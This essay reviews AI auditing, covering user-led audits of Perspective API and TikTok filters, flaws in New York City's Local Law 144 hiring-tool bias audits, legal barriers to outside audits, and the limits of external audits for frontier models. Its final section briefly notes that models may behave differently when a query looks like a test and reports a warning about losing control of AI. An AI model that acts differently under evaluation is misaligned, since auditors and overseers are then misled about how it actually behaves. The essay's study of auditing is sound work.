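In all these studies, experts chose the questions. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon, Metaxa and colleagues point out that an expert audit can test only the hypotheses that experts think of. Users see effects in their own communities that experts don't. The team built IndieLabel, a tool that people without technical training used to audit Perspective API, a widely used system that scores comments for toxicity. Each person rated a few comments. The tool then predicted how that person would rate the rest and showed where they would probably disagree with Perspective API.

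According to Stanford HAI, these users found the problems that experts had already reported and some new ones. For example, the system missed veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. The tool lets one person run a large audit, but most of the ratings are predictions. If the tool predicts someone's rating wrongly, the error can look like a fault in Perspective API.

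People also test software without any researcher's help. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studied several cases in which ordinary users exposed harmful behaviour in systems they used every day. The Daily Dot reported a similar case on TikTok, where users posted the results of an AI photo filter. One woman tried it eight times and wrote that each time it turned her into a "white lady" who would have signed the Chinese Exclusion Act, an 1880s US law that banned immigration from China. A Black woman showed that it had lightened her skin, and another showed that it had made her face thinner. An expert audit of race and gender could easily have missed the change in face shape.

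Getting the same result eight times makes it unlikely that the first was a fluke, but all eight attempts used the same face. People are also more likely to post a shocking picture than an ordinary one, so the videos can't show how often the filter lightens skin. To measure that, an auditor would have to choose photographs of people with different skin tones in advance, run each one through the filter several times, and count every result. Developers also have difficulty with users' reports, and *WeAudit* (2025) notes that researchers know little about how to help users produce findings that developers can act on.

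Metaxa's group has taught teenagers to do this more systematically. In *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), 13 teenagers built small machine-learning applications and audited each other's. In *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the audit was of a commercial product. Over two weeks, 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 audited the generative model behind Effect House, TikTok's tool for making filters. They chose to study how the model represents people in different occupations, picked the inputs, and recorded about 1,200 tests in a shared spreadsheet.

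The teenagers decided to look at age as well as race and gender, which professional audits rarely do. This fits the claim in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) that users often find harmful biases in image generators that experts miss. *Rapid Testing, Duck Lips, and Tilted Cameras* (2026), by Vogelstein, Konda and colleagues including Metaxa, similarly argues that young people's long experience with social media puts them in a unique position to examine its AI.

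The researchers checked the teenagers' work by doing their own analysis. They counted slightly different numbers of changes in race, gender and age, but reached similar conclusions. This is encouraging evidence that beginners can carry out a sound audit when someone helps them structure it. It is weaker evidence of what they would do alone, because the researchers designed the workshop and the teenagers came from a four-year after-school science programme. All but one identified as African American, Asian American or multiracial, so they may have noticed problems that a typical group of auditors would overlook. But 14 volunteers can't show which problems matter most to teenagers in general.

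## Can outside audits hold AI companies to account?

The teenagers who audited Effect House could document how its model behaved, but TikTok didn't have to answer them. Most outside auditors are in the same position. In 2026 Metaxa and ten co-authors published *Auditing AI*, a short book for lawyers, managers and others who have to judge a system they can't inspect. The co-authors include Christian Sandvig, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

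The book defines an audit more broadly than the 2021 monograph did. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes the definition as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. Under this definition, an evaluation by someone the company hires and gives inside access can count as an audit.

Metaxa told Penn Engineering that they hope lawmakers will require public audits when companies use AI in high-stakes settings. They also hope regulators will make companies cooperate with auditors and hand over data, as companies must in a financial audit. Buyers can act without waiting for a law, and Metaxa wants them to ask for an audit report before signing a contract for an AI tool.

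A large customer who refuses to sign a contract may influence a vendor more than a critical paper does. But the risk often falls on someone other than the buyer. An employer may buy software to screen applicants faster and never learn which ones it wrongly rejected, so pressure from buyers can't replace the law.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first US law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have needed an independent audit of the tool every year. They must publish a summary on their website and notify candidates. The audit reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, but the law sets no minimum standard and requires no action if the results are bad.

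In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, with Metaxa as senior author, collected every bias audit they could find. The search took hundreds of hours because employers posted the results in different places and the team knew of no public list kept by the city. Some employers erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The team found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often processes applications automatically.

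### Applicants missing from the numbers

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule.

Suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex. The auditor reports how many such applicants there were but leaves them out of the calculation, so the published ratio stays at 0.8, even though the true ratio depends on how many of these women were selected.

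| Case | Women who applied | Women selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Tool rejected all 20 | 120 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Tool selected all 20 | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real audits. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* other applicants are of unknown group, the group's selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). In the collection, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate a range, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

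That is a worst case, because it assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group the team was calculating for. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%. Neither number is an estimate of how many tools broke the four-fifths rule. Employers know whether the tool selected the applicants who gave no details. Disclosing this could remove much of the uncertainty, and the paper recommends that auditors report it.

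Even in the published figures, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex combined. In an earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), 96% of the 386 ratios collected were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low ratio to count towards the 53%. In a small group, a low ratio can easily arise by chance.

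The ratio, whether low or high, also can't prove whether a tool discriminates. Unlike a résumé study, a bias audit compares whoever applied, whatever their qualifications. If the women who applied were better qualified than the men, a tool that penalised women could still select both at the same rate.

### Audits without real applicants

The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little real data. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports, and in another 9% it was unclear which kind they used. One audit used a random number generator to score invented applicants. Random scores do not depend on race or sex, so with enough applicants such an audit will find almost no disparity, however biased the actual tool is.

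Real data can mislead too. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others contained some identical results, and readers couldn't tell why.

For tools that score applicants, the law bases the impact ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the 20 top scorers, who are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

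Some vendors nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't say how many applicants were in each group. Metaxa called the law "a start" in the Penn interview, but Head and Metaxa wrote "it sucks" in their lecture slides.

### Null compliance and weak enforcement

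Outsiders can't tell from the small number of audits how many employers are breaking the law, because employers have wide freedom to decide whether their software counts as an automated decision tool. An employer that posts no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". An employer with bad results also has a reason to decide that it never needed an audit.

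The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action it had taken. That December, the New York State Comptroller published a review calling the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

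Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws against technology companies. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, warns of more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. This could produce more audits. But under Local Law 144, the department checks that employers publish audits and give notice, while the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the city's ban on discrimination.

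*Auditing the Audits* makes ten recommendations for future laws. Employers would have to register an audit with the regulator before they started using a tool. The regulator would publish all audits in one place, in a standard machine-readable format, and keep the old ones. Auditors would test for discrimination by disability, age and pregnancy as well as race and sex, use cut-offs like those employers apply, and get more than black-box access where feasible. Published rules would set out when an auditor may say that a tool has passed. These changes would make the audits much more useful, but registration would do little about null compliance if employers could still decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

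### Permission to look

An auditor who tests a website without the owner's help may face legal trouble. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986 against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Many researchers feared that this included breaking a website's terms of service, for example by creating fake profiles. Sandvig and others, who wanted to test job sites for discrimination, sued the government with the ACLU's help. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms for such research would not be a crime under the act.

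Sandvig Lab's *Projects* goes further and says the Supreme Court has since affirmed the right of researchers and journalists to audit AI. That seems too strong. The Court's main ruling on the act, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), concerned a police officer who misused a database. The Court read the act narrowly but did not decide whether a website's terms can make access unauthorised. A company can also sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

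Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to its advertising data, citing users' privacy and its own settlement with the FTC. The FTC replied in a letter signed by Levine, who was then at the commission, that the settlement did not prevent this kind of research.

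The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to some internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, so that they can study risks to society. A national regulator decides on each request. This is close to the compulsory cooperation that Metaxa wants. This right applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers an AI company only if the company runs one.

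### Audits that protect the company

A company that invites an auditor in can use a weak audit to make its product look safe, which critics call audit-washing. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, records warnings that both mandatory and voluntary audits can turn into box-ticking. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, blames vague terminology, which lets an assessment appear rigorous while ignoring real risks.

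An honest audit can also measure the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, but the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that checked only how accurately the software predicted cost could have passed it.

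Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that auditors should also ask who set a system's goal and who benefits from it. Researchers found this fault through an audit that compared the scores with data on patients' health. Auditors can therefore question a system's goal, but they need the right data and the freedom to choose what to ask. Pymetrics' auditors had partly given up that freedom.

### Do companies change?

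Even a public and damaging finding may take years to have an effect. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers discriminate in who saw their ads, but the US Justice Department did not reach a settlement with the company until 2022. According to Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l’IA*, Facebook said throughout this period that it had solved the problem, while journalists and researchers kept finding new evidence that it had not. Under the settlement, Facebook paid about $115,000, removed the feature at issue and accepted regular independent audits. Guillaud thinks such cases show that audits are slow and barely punish companies, but calls audits the least bad option.

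Head and Metaxa cite a 2024 paper by Abeba Birhane and colleagues for the point that only some audits lead to accountability. Diakopoulos explains that this is to be expected, because an audit produces information that a court, regulator, customer or campaign group still has to use.

The best evidence that publicity can be enough to hold companies to account comes from audits of facial analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later tested the three companies again and found that their error rates for these women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found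 that Amazon's software still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 23%.

Head and Metaxa say in their slides that the companies contacted after the first audit improved and the others did not. Raji and Buolamwini's study can't quite show that, because the first audit didn't measure Amazon and Kairos, which may also have improved from a worse start. The study also used the same photographs as the first audit, so some of the improvement may be specific to those photographs. Still, such large gains at all three named companies, soon after the bad publicity, are hard to explain by chance.

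This case was unusually favourable to the auditors. Software that recognises more faces is a better product, so the companies had a commercial reason to fix the fault. American Airlines had no such reason to fix SABRE, and it took a federal rule to end the bias.

### Frontier AI

In October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI. According to The Chief, he said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Audits of frontier AI, the most capable models, increasingly have to deal with such dangers, and outside audits are poorly suited to them.

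The first difficulty is that an outsider can usually test a model only once the public can use it, which is too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Diakopoulos says that audits before release are particularly necessary for high-risk or rare scenarios, and that external auditors can take part only if the company invites them or the law requires it.

Rare failures are also hard to find from outside. If a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, an auditor who sends 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but if users send a billion queries, the failure will happen about 1,000 times. Models may also behave differently when a query looks like a test, which makes behavioural evidence harder to interpret.

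Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to a model's internals. With the model's parameters, auditors can search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing at them, and examine how the model works internally. They can also train a copy further to see whether its safeguards survive, which is a serious concern if someone might steal the model. The paper also calls for access to documents and training data. Companies can protect their secrets by letting auditors run any test through a remote connection without copying the model. *Auditing the Audits* suggests the same arrangement for future laws on hiring tools, so Metaxa's team does not treat outside testing as sufficient either.

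The argument for auditing from outside is independence. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* says organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than external evaluators. An invited auditor may also lack independence, because the developer can limit the questions, restrict what the auditor publishes and choose someone else next time. Bogen describes this as a trade-off between access and credibility. An outsider with an ordinary account is free of these pressures and tests the product as users receive it, including filters that the model's parameters alone would not reveal.

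Diakopoulos proposes matching auditors' access to the question they are investigating. The abortion-law audit needed only the chatbots' answers and the text of the law. Testing whether further training would remove a model's safeguards requires the model itself, or the means to train it.

A law could require AI developers to give access to auditors they did not choose. Metaxa's comparison with financial audits lends some support to this idea, but it also shows a risk, because companies usually pick and pay their financial auditors. *Auditing the Audits* raises the possibility of licensing AI auditors and preventing companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion. Local Law 144 required the auditor to be independent, but it did not require a licence or prevent companies from shopping around.
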